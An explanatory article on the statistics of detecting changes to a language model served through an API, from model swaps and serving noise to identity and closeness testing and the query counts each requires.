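# How many queries it takes to detect a change in a model behind an API

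## What is being compared, and what counts as a query?

Most people who use a large language model do so through an API (application programming interface), sending text to a provider's server and getting text back. The provider can change what runs on that server at any time, with or without notice. Users cannot look inside, but they can send prompts and compare the answers with answers from a known state of the model. Answers vary by chance even when nothing has changed, and each one costs money, so the number needed for the comparison matters a good deal.

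Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how little has to change for a chatbot to behave differently. In May 2025, its account on X began to bring up alleged violence against white people in South Africa. According to xAI's statement, reprinted by VentureBeat, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14 to the bot's system prompt, the block of instructions that the operator puts before whatever the user types. xAI had given the same explanation for an episode in February (The Decoder, 2025). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts a third incident that year, which xAI attributed to a bad update. Nothing in xAI's account of the May incident suggests that anyone changed the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model itself. xAI began publishing its system prompts after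 that incident, but readers have to trust that the server runs the published text.

### From prompt to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary (Meta's Llama 3 has 128,256 of them). The softmax formula turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

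Here $T$ is the temperature, which the user can often set. The server draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats this until the answer ends. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

Suppose that only two tokens, "yes" and "no", have any appreciable probability. At temperature $T$, the probability of "yes" is then $1/(1+e^{-\text{gap}/T})$, which depends on the logits only through the gap between them ("yes" minus "no"). As $T$ approaches zero, the model almost always outputs the token with the higher logit. With a gap of 0.85, for example, it outputs "yes" 70% of the time at $T=1$ and 99.98% of the time at $T=0.1$.

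For a tester, a model is a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over answers. A query is one request to the API, with a prompt and settings, that returns one answer drawn from that distribution. Ten requests with the same prompt are ten queries. The system prompt, sampling rules, software and hardware all affect the distribution, so the tester can only compare the output of the whole system.

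Some changes to that arrangement save the provider money. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so the model needs less memory. A swap puts a different model behind the same name. In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Chauvin notes in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that although the change was publicly announced, software already calling the old name silently got an entirely different model. In partial substitution, the provider swaps the model on only a fraction of requests. Other changes are meant to alter the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, does this by changing the weights, while a new system prompt leaves the weights unchanged. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) also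 includes unintended changes, such as the infrastructure bugs that degraded some of Claude's answers in 2025.

### A test for a difference

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two samples. The tester fixes a set of prompts and how often each one comes up. Let $P$ be the distribution of answers from the reference model or endpoint, and $Q$ the distribution of answers from the API under test. The null hypothesis is that $P = Q$ on these prompts, and the alternative is that they differ on at least one. The tester collects answers from both sides, computes a score that increases with the difference between the samples, and reports a change if the score passes a threshold.

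Such a test can report a change when there is none, or miss a change that is there. Its false-alarm rate is the probability of the first error, which testers often cap at 5%. Its power is the probability that it detects a real change. Raising the threshold for reporting a change lowers both, so many studies also give the ROC AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The query complexity of a testing problem is the smallest number of queries that a test can use to reach stated error rates. A lower bound is a number of queries that every test needs, and an upper bound is a number that is enough for some known test.

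All of this depends on how far apart $P$ and $Q$ are. The usual measure is the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event:

$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

Suppose the reference model answers "yes" 70% of the time, the altered model answers "yes" 65% of the time, and both otherwise answer "no". The total variation distance (TV) between them is half of 0.05 + 0.05, or 0.05. If a tester makes one query and reports a change whenever the answer is "no", the false-alarm rate is 30% and the power is 35%. No other rule based on one answer can make the power exceed the false-alarm rate by more than five percentage points.

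When a test uses many prompts, the relevant distance is the average across them. If TV is 0.5 on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest, the distance is 0.005 for a tester who draws prompts at random from the set, but 0.5 for one who knows which prompt to send. The distance also depends on the sampling settings. At a temperature of 0.1, the 70% and 65% above become 99.98% and 99.80%, so the distance shrinks to about 0.002 even though the change in the model is the same.

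No finite number of queries proves that nothing has changed. Suppose an altered model behaves exactly like the old one except that, once in a thousand queries on average, it gives an answer the old one never gives. After 200 queries, the chance that no such answer has appeared is $0.999^{200}$, or about 82%, and in that case the responses could equally have come from an unchanged model. With 3,000 queries the chance falls to about 5%, but that many queries would probably miss a change that appears once in a million. The test also doesn't show how the model answers prompts that nobody sent. If a test detects no change, the tester can conclude only that it would probably have detected a change larger than some stated distance on the prompts used.

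### Where the reference comes from, and what the API returns

Gao and colleagues name two uses for such a test, which differ mainly in where the reference answers come from. A user who asks whether an API has changed since last month needs answers saved from last month. Once the model has changed, the user can't collect more of them, so the size of the reference sample is fixed. A user who asks whether an API serves the model it names can collect new reference answers at any time, either from the developer's own endpoint or, if the weights are public, from a copy they run themselves. For closed models, the developer's endpoint is the only source, and agreement with it shows that the two endpoints match but not which model either one runs.

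With text-only access, the tester sees only the text of each answer. With log-probability access, the API also returns the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. One query then gives a token's probability directly, with some noise, whereas estimating it from text to within a few percentage points would take hundreds of repeated queries. Not many endpoints offer this. On OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models from many providers, Chauvin and colleagues got log-probabilities from 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%), for between 5 and 20 tokens at a time. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) reports usable first-token log-probabilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, while the other closed endpoints in that trial refused the request or returned none.

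The third kind of access is a reference copy, a trusted copy of the claimed model that the tester can run and inspect locally. It works well with an API that returns only text. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, uses the local weights to calculate how surprising each returned text would be if the claimed model had written it. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) needs only text from the copy, not probabilities. For each API reply, the local model writes eight replies to the same prompt, and the test compares the texts.

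### Queries, tokens and money

Published figures are hard to compare, partly because some include the queries used to sample the reference, which is done once, and others count only the queries repeated at each later test. The text-only monitoring scheme of Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues uses 250 queries for the reference (50 answers to each of five prompts), in addition to a search for suitable prompts. Each later check takes three answers per prompt, or 15 queries. Hourly checks cost $0.52 per endpoint per year on average, and the initial stage costs $0.0045. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, do even more of the work up front. They collect labelled answers from the reference and from likely substitutes, use these to calculate how many queries a given reliability requires, and fix that number before querying the suspect endpoint.

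Providers bill tokens rather than queries. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues compared three tests, each of which takes ten answers per prompt from either side:

| What the test compares | Prompts | Queries per test | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to algebra questions | 100 | 2,000 | 210,000 | 9,900 | $332 |
| Completions of up to 50 tokens | 25 | 500 | 29,000 | 20,000 | $146 |
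| Log-probabilities of one token | 1 | 20 | 28 | 20 | $0.14 |

The yearly costs assume GPT-4.1 prices and one request per prompt per hour. The test on completions sends a quarter as many queries as the algebra test but gets back twice as many tokens. The price of a test can also change when the number of queries doesn't. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, which rules out one-token queries there. Using a reference copy moves some of the computation to the tester's own machine. One API-TAIL audit takes 200 requests, less than $0.16 in API charges, and two to eight minutes on a GPU.

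The query is still the natural unit for the statistics. Zhang and colleagues count their query budget in independent calls because evidence builds up across separate answers, not within one long response. A long answer contains more information than a single token, but each of its tokens depends on the ones before it.

### Same weights, different answers

Servers often return different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, when the answer should be the same every time. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

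The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the sum. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. The order varies mainly because servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch determines how the program splits up its sums. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so it varies randomly from the individual user's point of view. He shows that a more common explanation, that the parallel parts of a GPU finish in random order, is mostly irrelevant, since a server that gets exactly the same set of requests repeats its computation bit for bit. When He substituted routines that add in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. These routines were slower. In a separate trial, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds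 instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode of this kind for SGLang, a program for serving models, but a user can't easily tell whether a provider has switched it on.

This variation between identical requests is serving noise, and most of it is tiny. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times alongside varying other requests and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities moved by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% moved by as much as 5%. The larger movements were in probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. The logits varied by about the same amount across the whole range, but the softmax shrinks the effect near 0 and 1. With two tokens at $T=1$, a small shift $d$ in the logit gap moves a probability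 $p$ by about $p(1-p)d$, which is $d/4$ at $p=0.5$ and about $d/100$ at $p=0.99$.

Batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version can also each change what the same weights produce, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, trace the differences between GPUs to software libraries that use different routines for different chips, and to undocumented arithmetic inside the chips. They ran seven matrix multiplications on three generations of Nvidia GPU. With the vendor's routines, none of the seven gave the same bits on all three, even at 32-bit precision. All seven did with the team's own fixed-order routines, although these cover only part of the model's computation. Some differences that looked like hardware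 noise came from a changed system prompt. Llama 3.2's prompt template includes the current date, and when the team's runs spanned two calendar days, up to 37.6% of prompts diverged between GPUs for that reason alone.

Strict equality is unprovable and usually false in practice. Two honest providers serving the same weights can have slightly different output distributions, and a test of $P = Q$ with enough queries will eventually flag them. The tester therefore has to decide which differences count as a change, and published tests use different criteria. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues count any systematic difference, whatever its source, because it can disrupt an application or a replication. They treat random fluctuation around a stable average as part of the distribution. Zhang and colleagues want to catch gateways that cheat on price, so they don't target changes in temperature or reasoning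 effort. Their live audit still flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering the same model, which they attribute to differences in quantization and low-level software. These results count as detections or false alarms depending on what the customer thought they were buying.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) defines a false positive as an alarm about an endpoint that serves the claimed model under the reference configuration. This leaves open how to classify an alarm about an honest provider that uses other settings. API-TAIL instead widens the null hypothesis to include 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, default system prompts, precision levels and penalties on repeated words. It sets the threshold so that each configuration should cause an alarm at most 5% of the time. The penalties are included because the developer of one of the tested models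 applies one on its own endpoint, which would otherwise fail the audit. This tolerance reduces the test's power, because each accepted configuration can raise the threshold, and a substitute then has to differ more from the claimed model to cause an alarm.

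## How many samples does it take to see a change on a single prompt?

In the simplest version of the problem, a tester sends the same prompt repeatedly and knows the exact probability of each answer before and after the change. Real testers seldom know that much. But a test that has to catch a range of changes must also catch this one, so harder versions of the problem need at least as many queries.

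### Two known distributions

Let $P$ be the distribution of answers before the change and $Q$ the distribution after it. For each answer $y$, the tester computes the likelihood ratio $Q(y)/P(y)$, which is how many times more likely the changed model is to give that answer than the original. The tester then multiplies these ratios and reports a change if the product passes a threshold. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that no other test with the same false-alarm rate is more likely to detect the change.

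Suppose a model answers "yes" to a prompt with probability 0.50 before a change and 0.51 after it, and otherwise answers "no". Each "yes" multiplies the likelihood ratio of changed to unchanged by 1.02, and each "no" multiplies it by 0.98, so its logarithm moves up or down by about 0.02 per answer. The logarithm rises by an average of 0.0002 per answer if the model has changed and falls by the same amount if it hasn't. After $n$ answers, the expected totals in the two cases are $0.0004n$ apart, and each total has a standard deviation of about $0.02\sqrt{n}$. A test with 5% false alarms and 95% power needs the expected totals to be 3.29 standard deviations apart (1.645 for each kind of error), which requires $\sqrt{n} \approx 164.5$, or about 27,000 queries. The tester then expects 13,500 "yes" answers from the old model and 13,770 from the new one, and reports a change if there are more than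 13,635.

If the probability moves from 0.50 to 0.60 instead, each step is ten times as large and the average drift is a hundred times as large, so about 270 queries are enough. Under this square law, a change one tenth the size takes a hundred times as many queries.

The figure of 27,000 applies when the tester knows that the probability can only have gone up. Detecting a shift in either direction takes about 32,500 samples. If the tester also has to estimate the old probability from saved answers, the test needs about 65,000 saved answers and 65,000 new ones. Cutting both error rates from 5% to 0.1% raises the 27,000 to about 95,000, which is only about 3.5 times as many samples for a fiftyfold reduction in errors.

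### An answer that never occurred before

Now suppose the changed model gives, 1% of the time, an answer that the old model never gave. The likelihood ratio of that answer is infinite, so a single occurrence proves that the model has changed. The tester misses the change only if the answer does not appear in $n$ queries, which has probability $0.99^n$. This drops below 5% at 299 queries, and the test never raises a false alarm. The tester could stop at 293 queries by using the permitted 5% of false alarms, reporting a change at random in one out of twenty cases where the answer did not appear.

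Detecting that an answer has disappeared can take a different number of queries than detecting a new one if the tester tolerates different rates of false alarms and misses. If the old model gave some answer 1% of the time and the new one never does, the tester can only notice its absence. The false-alarm rate is now $0.99^n$, the chance that the old model would not give the answer in $n$ queries. Keeping this rate below 5% again takes 299 queries. A tester who tolerates only 0.1% false alarms needs 688 queries to detect the disappearance, but still only 299 to detect, with 95% power, a new answer given 1% of the time. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) uses this pair of distributions to show that the number of samples can depend on which of the two is the null hypothesis.

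All this concerns rare answers to a prompt the tester has chosen. Changes that show up only on rare prompts are harder to detect, since the tester may never send one of those prompts.

### Why the two cases differ by a factor of 90

The total variation distance is 0.01 both for the shift from 0.50 to 0.51 and for the new answer, so it can't explain why one takes 27,000 queries and the other 300. Falahatgar, Jafarpour and colleagues (2018), in *Faster Algorithms for Testing under Conditional Sampling*, set the same two cases side by side and switch to a chi-squared distance for this reason. The more common choice is the squared Hellinger distance:

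$$h^2(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y \left(\sqrt{P(y)} - \sqrt{Q(y)}\right)^2 = 1 - \sum_y \sqrt{P(y)\,Q(y)}$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common (some authors leave out the factor of one half). The square roots magnify differences between small probabilities. When a probability goes from 0 to 0.01 its root goes from 0 to 0.1, but from 0.50 to 0.51 the root moves by only 0.007. For several changes in the probability of one answer, the numbers at 5% false alarms and 95% power are:

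| Probability before | Probability after | TV | Squared Hellinger distance | Queries (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 27,000 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.00013 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00087 | 1,600 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0050 | 300 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.0051 | 270 |

In every row, the number of queries is roughly $1.4/h^2$. The last two rows have almost the same Hellinger distance and take almost the same number of queries, although their total variation distances differ by a factor of ten.

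The two distances constrain each other. Since $|P-Q| = |\sqrt{P}-\sqrt{Q}|\,(\sqrt{P}+\sqrt{Q})$, a line or two of algebra gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,TV^2 \;\le\; h^2 \;\le\; TV$$

So $1/h^2$ always lies between $1/TV$ and $2/TV^2$, and a larger value means more samples are needed. It is at the upper end of this range for a small shift in a probability near one half, and within a factor of two of the lower end when the model starts giving a new answer.

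In the earlier example of a drop from 70% to 65% "yes", lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 shrinks the total variation distance from 0.05 to about 0.002. The number of queries needed rises from about 950 to about 3,100, far less than the roughly 700-fold increase implied by the square law, because at the lower temperature the change makes a rare answer ("no") ten times as common.

### What no test can beat

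The lower bound comes from a two-point argument, which considers only two possible distributions of answers, $P$ and $Q$. A test reports a change for some sequences of $n$ answers and not for others, so its power minus its false-alarm rate is at most the total variation distance between $P^n$ and $Q^n$, the distributions of whole sequences. A test with 5% false alarms and 95% power needs that distance to be at least 0.90.

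The total variation distance between sequences has no simple formula in terms of the distance between single answers. The Hellinger distance does, because the sum $\sum\sqrt{PQ}$ for independent answers is just a product:

$$1 - h^2(P^n,Q^n) = \left(1-h^2(P,Q)\right)^n$$

An inequality due to Le Cam, which Oechtering presents in lecture slides together with this product rule, converts back to total variation:

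$$TV(P^n,Q^n) \le \sqrt{1-\left(1-h^2(P,Q)\right)^{2n}}$$

Setting the left side to 0.90 and solving for $n$ gives $n \ge 0.83/h^2$ when $h^2$ is small. For the shift from 0.50 to 0.51, no test can reach this level with fewer than about 16,600 queries. The two error probabilities of the best likelihood-ratio test add up to at most $(1-h^2)^n$, or about $e^{-nh^2}$, so 46,000 queries are enough to bring the sum down to 10%. The number actually needed is 27,000, which lies between these two bounds.

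The exponential also explains the logarithm in the general rule that the number of samples is of order $\log(1/\text{error})/h^2$ ("of order" means up to a constant factor). According to Pensia and colleagues, earlier work had established this rule for equal error rates. Their formula covers unequal rates, where related divergences can replace the Hellinger distance. *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (2025) gives a shorter proof with explicit constants, and its upper bound is about four times the lower bound when the permitted error is small.

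### A known reference and an unknown change

A tester usually doesn't know what the altered model would do. Computer scientists call this problem distribution testing. *A Survey on Distribution Testing* (Canonne, 2020) gives the usual definition, in which the test must accept with probability at least 2/3 if the distribution has a given property, and reject with probability at least 2/3 if it is further than $\varepsilon$ from having it. Here the property is being equal to the reference, and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest total variation distance that the tester wants to catch. Either verdict is acceptable for anything in between. The 2/3 is a convention, since a majority vote over 25 independent runs brings both error probabilities below 5%.

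If the changed distribution could be any distribution at least $\varepsilon$ from the reference, the tester can't compute a likelihood ratio. Estimating the whole distribution would work, but with $k$ possible answers it takes on the order of $k/\varepsilon^2$ samples. Identity testing, which checks an unknown distribution against a fully known reference, takes only on the order of $\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case.

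The saving comes from counting collisions, or pairs of identical answers. Suppose the reference gives each of $k$ answers with probability $1/k$. Two draws then agree with probability $1/k$, the lowest possible for any distribution on $k$ answers. If the model changes to a distribution at distance $\varepsilon$ or more from the reference, that probability rises to at least $(1+4\varepsilon^2)/k$. The tester can form about $m^2/2$ pairs from $m$ answers, so the expected number of collisions is about $m^2/2k$ for the reference and at least $1+4\varepsilon^2$ times that after the change. The count varies randomly by about its square root, $m/\sqrt{2k}$. The expected increase exceeds this variation once $m$ is of order $\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon^2$.

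Suppose a prompt has 10,000 equally likely answers, and a change makes half of them 1.5 times as likely and the other half 0.5 times as likely ($\varepsilon = 0.25$). With 2,000 queries, the tester expects 200 collisions from the reference model and 250 from the altered one, with standard deviations of 14 and 16. A threshold of about 223 collisions gives a 5% false alarm rate and 95% power. The 2,000 queries cover fewer than a fifth of the possible answers.

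Detecting the change takes many more queries when the tester doesn't know which answers it affected. A tester who knew which half of the answers had become more likely could count how often the model's answers fall in that half. The share would go from 50% to 75%, and about 40 queries would be enough.

Goldreich and Ron introduced the collision test in 2000 and proved that it works with order $\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon^4$ samples. Paninski proved in 2008 that every test needs at least order $\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon^2$. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2016) showed through a tighter analysis that the original test already achieves Paninski's bound. The $\sqrt{k}$ comes from the birthday paradox. With far fewer than $\sqrt{k}$ answers, the tester will probably see no repeats, and a list of answers that are all different looks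 the same whether the model is choosing among all $k$ answers or among a random half of them.

These results describe how the number of samples grows, but their constants are of little use for planning. The theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues guarantees a success rate of 3/4 with $3200\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon^2$ samples, where their $\varepsilon$ is twice the total variation distance. In the worked case, that is 1.28 million queries, although 2,000 are enough.

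### How the reference matters

Language models rarely spread their answers evenly. On most prompts a few answers take most of the probability, and then $\sqrt{k}$ can be far too high. Valiant and Valiant, in *An Automatic Inequality Prover and Instance Optimal Identity Testing*, replaced the worst case with a number for each individual reference distribution. Except in rather odd cases, the number of samples is of order

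$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_{2/3}}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{where } \lVert P\rVert_{2/3} = \Big(\sum_y P(y)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}$$

The norm $\lVert P\rVert_{2/3}$ is largest when all $k$ possible answers are equally likely, in which case it equals $\sqrt{k}$. If the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary were all equally likely, the norm would be about 358. If there were infinitely many possible answers, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, it would be only about 2.2.

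The full theorem has two refinements that matter for a model at low temperature. The sum excludes the most likely answer, along with the least likely answers up to a total probability of about $\varepsilon$, and the number of samples has a minimum of order $1/\varepsilon$. If the reference gives one answer almost every time, nothing is left in the sum and only the minimum applies. Detecting an unknown change then takes no more queries, in order of magnitude, than the 300 needed to detect the new answer.

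Valiant and Valiant's test resembles Pearson's chi-squared test, which adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. That division gives very rare answers so much weight that their random variation can hide differences in the others, and the chi-squared test can need more samples than learning the entire distribution would. Valiant and Valiant instead divide by $P(y)^{2/3}$ and subtract the part of each squared difference that chance alone would produce. They pool the rarest answers into a separate count and report a change if that count is too high.

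A tester can use these results only if the probabilities $P(y)$ are available. If the model's weights are public, the tester can compute them for any short answer by running a reference copy. $k$ grows with every token added to the answer. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar, 2025) extends the theory to text of unlimited length by cutting off the unlikely long strings. This adds a term of order $k/\log k$ to the number of samples needed, where $k$ is the number of strings that remain.

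### Two unknown sources

With a closed model, the tester has only samples from both sides. This is closeness testing, and Batu and colleagues first posed it in this form in 2000. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, settled the worst case. The number of samples needed from each source is of order

$$\max\left(\frac{k^{2/3}}{\varepsilon^{4/3}},\ \frac{\sqrt{k}}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

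where $k$ is again the number of possible answers and $\varepsilon$ the distance to be caught.

Their test also comes down to collisions. Let $X_y$ and $Y_y$ be the number of times that answer $y$ occurs in the first and the second sample. The score is

$$Z = \sum_y \frac{(X_y-Y_y)^2 - X_y - Y_y}{X_y+Y_y}$$

and the sum runs over the answers that occur at all. An answer that occurs only once, in either sample, adds nothing. One that occurs twice in the same sample adds 1, and one that occurs once in each sample subtracts 1. If the two sources are the same, each occurrence is equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss, and the score is zero on average. If they differ, matches within a sample are more common than matches across the two samples, and the score rises.

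This is harder than identity testing because common answers can hide the ones that differ. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) describes a hard case, and Chan's team built a version with the right dependence on $\varepsilon$. In that version, with 10,000 possible answers and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, both models put 70% of their probability on the same set of about 1,600 answers. Each puts the remaining 30% on about 2,500 answers that the other never gives.

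A tester who knows the reference distribution needs only nine queries to detect this change with 95% power, because three in ten of the changed model's answers are ones the reference model can't produce. A tester who has only samples can't tell whether an answer seen on one side is exclusive to that model or is a shared answer that happened not to appear in the other sample. This tester has to rely on repeated answers, but most repeats are of shared answers and add only noise. Detecting the change by comparing the number of matches within and across the samples takes about 2,400 answers from each side.

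The two expressions in the formula are equal at $\varepsilon = k^{-1/4}$, which is 0.1 for 10,000 possible answers. For smaller changes, the second is larger and matches the worst-case bound for identity testing. Knowing the reference distribution then saves at most a constant factor in the worst case, though it can still save a lot for particular distributions. *Local minimax rates for closeness testing of discrete distributions* (2019) adapts the bound to the shape of the distributions and finds closeness testing substantially harder than identity testing over a wide range of cases. Valiant and Valiant recount a related result from Acharya and colleagues. If a likelihood-ratio test can tell two known distributions apart with $m$ samples, a test that knows neither distribution can do it with about $m^{3/2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no such test can always do it with fewer than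 order $m^{7/6}$.

Even the new answer that occurs 1% of the time takes more samples to detect when the tester has only saved answers to compare with. Its absence from 300 saved answers doesn't show that the old model never gave it. If the tester has equal numbers of new and saved answers and the model hasn't changed, five occurrences would all fall among the new answers one time in 32, which is below 5%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least five occurrences, the tester needs about 900 new answers and just as many saved ones.

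### Small differences that should not count

All these bounds assume that an unchanged model matches the reference exactly. Serving noise makes this false for most APIs, so a tester may prefer to accept any distance below some $\varepsilon_1$ and report any distance above a larger $\varepsilon_2$. Canonne's survey calls this tolerant testing, and it can take far more samples. Chan and colleagues cite a result that, for fixed distances, tolerant closeness testing takes order $k/\log k$ samples instead of $k^{2/3}$, which is nearly as many as learning both distributions. Some of the best identity tests tolerate a distance of about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$ without extra samples, which is a large fraction of $\varepsilon$ when there are two possible answers but only a hundredth of it when there are 10,000.

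Most of the tolerance problem therefore comes from the number of possible answers. A prompt with two or three likely answers avoids it, along with most of the extra samples needed when you don't know what has changed. But such a prompt can only reveal changes that affect those few answers.

### Does it help to choose queries as one goes?

Unlike the testers so far, who decide in advance what to send, an adaptive tester chooses each query based on earlier answers. In some settings this greatly reduces the number of samples needed. Falahatgar and colleagues study a tester who can restrict each draw to a chosen subset of the answers, such as two tokens. Identity testing then takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of $k$. For closeness testing, the dependence on $k$ shrinks to $\log\log k$. Small changes still take many samples to detect, because the number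 grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for identity testing and as $1/\varepsilon^5$ for their closeness test. An ordinary API request can't restrict draws this way, because asking the model to choose between two answers is a new prompt with its own distribution.

Lei You (2026), in *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems*, proves a lower bound for adaptive audits with noisy answers. The paper is about whether a model does anything that a mixture of other models couldn't reproduce, but the bound itself is simpler than that. Each query returns a number, equal to a fixed value plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The value is either 0 or $\gamma$, and the auditor has to decide which. For an error probability of at most $\delta$, any procedure, adaptive or not, needs at least

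$$r \ge c\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

queries, where $c$ is a constant. This is minimax optimal, which means that some procedure matches it, up to a constant, in the worst case.

The proof is another two-point argument, but it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far apart the two distributions are. This divergence adds up over independent answers, reaching $r\gamma^2/2\sigma^2$ after $r$ queries, and the two error probabilities sum to at least half of $e^{-r\gamma^2/2\sigma^2}$. A total error of 10% therefore requires at least $3.2\,\sigma^2/\gamma^2$ queries. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, but a yes-or-no answer with probability near one half has a variance of 0.25, and using that variance with $\gamma = 0.01$ gives about 8,000 queries. This bound is weaker than the 16,600 from the Hellinger distance, but it also grows with the inverse square of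 $\gamma$.

Choosing queries adaptively can't help in this proof because Lei You assumes that every query has the same expected answer and the same noise. This case is enough to show that no adaptive method beats the square law in every case. The assumption is also quite accurate for a tester who repeats one prompt at fixed settings. But the proof doesn't show that all prompts are equally informative. On a language model, both the size of the change and the noise vary from prompt to prompt, and the square law doesn't apply to a prompt on which the change produces a new answer.

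The paper also gives an upper bound for a richer model, in which answers depend on the query through $d$ known features. Using a fixed set of $d$ well-chosen queries, and repeating each often enough to average out the noise, takes on the order of $d\,\sigma^2/\gamma^2$ queries per model, times a logarithmic factor. The paper describes the advantage over randomly chosen queries as an order of magnitude, but in its simulation the well-chosen queries reduced the number needed for a 5% error rate by a factor of 1.24.

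## How does the cost grow when whole completions are compared?

Most answers are longer than a token or two, and the number of possible answers multiplies with every token. Let $n$ now be the number of tokens in a completion. If each token can take only two values, there are $2^n$ possible completions. Identity testing needs order $\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon^2$ samples for $k$ possible answers, which means at least order $2^{n/2}$ completions in the worst case, even for large changes. For $n = 50$, that is about 33.6 million completions, or about $3 \times 10^{32}$ if each token has 20 candidates instead of two. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) propose a test of this kind for language models in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, but the number of samples grows exponentially with completion length, and they haven't run the test on a real model.

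These numbers assume that the tester treats each complete answer as a single item, so two answers that differ in one word count as no more alike than two that have nothing in common. But a language model writes one token at a time, and a tester who can step in between tokens can detect a change with far fewer queries.

### Supplying the beginning

In a prefix sampling query, the tester writes any beginning of a completion (a prefix) and gets the model's next token. In a prefix log-probability query, the API instead returns the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens. Since the probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, $n$ log-probability queries give the exact probability of any completion, even one so unlikely that the tester would never see it twice.

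This only works if the API lets the user write the start of the model's answer and have the model continue from there. Many theoretical results, including those of Falahatgar and colleagues described earlier, assume even more control, letting the tester restrict each draw to any set of answers. Adar, Fischer and Levi (2024), in *Improved Bounds for High-Dimensional Equivalence and Product Testing using Subcube Queries*, call this kind of access powerful but unrealistic, because anyone who can restrict a distribution to arbitrary sets probably has a full description of it already. Continuing from a prefix is more realistic, since language models already generate text that way.

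Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, work out how many prefix queries it takes to estimate the total variation distance between two models' completions to within $\varepsilon$, with 90% confidence. Their bounds depend on $K$, the largest number of tokens that can come next at any point. This can be far smaller than the vocabulary, because many servers draw only from the $k$ likeliest tokens (top-k sampling). Qwen's developers recommend $k = 20$, out of a vocabulary of 151,643. The last two columns of the table use $n = 50$, $K = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$:

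| What a query returns | Known method | Any method | Known method, example | Any method, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled token | $n^2K/\varepsilon^2$ | $nK/\varepsilon^2$ | 5,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Exact log-probabilities | $n/\varepsilon^2$ | $n/\varepsilon^2$ | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Log-probabilities with 1.9% noise | $(n+n^2\sigma^2)/\varepsilon^2$ | $(n+n\sigma^2)/\varepsilon^2$ | 5,100 | 5,000 |

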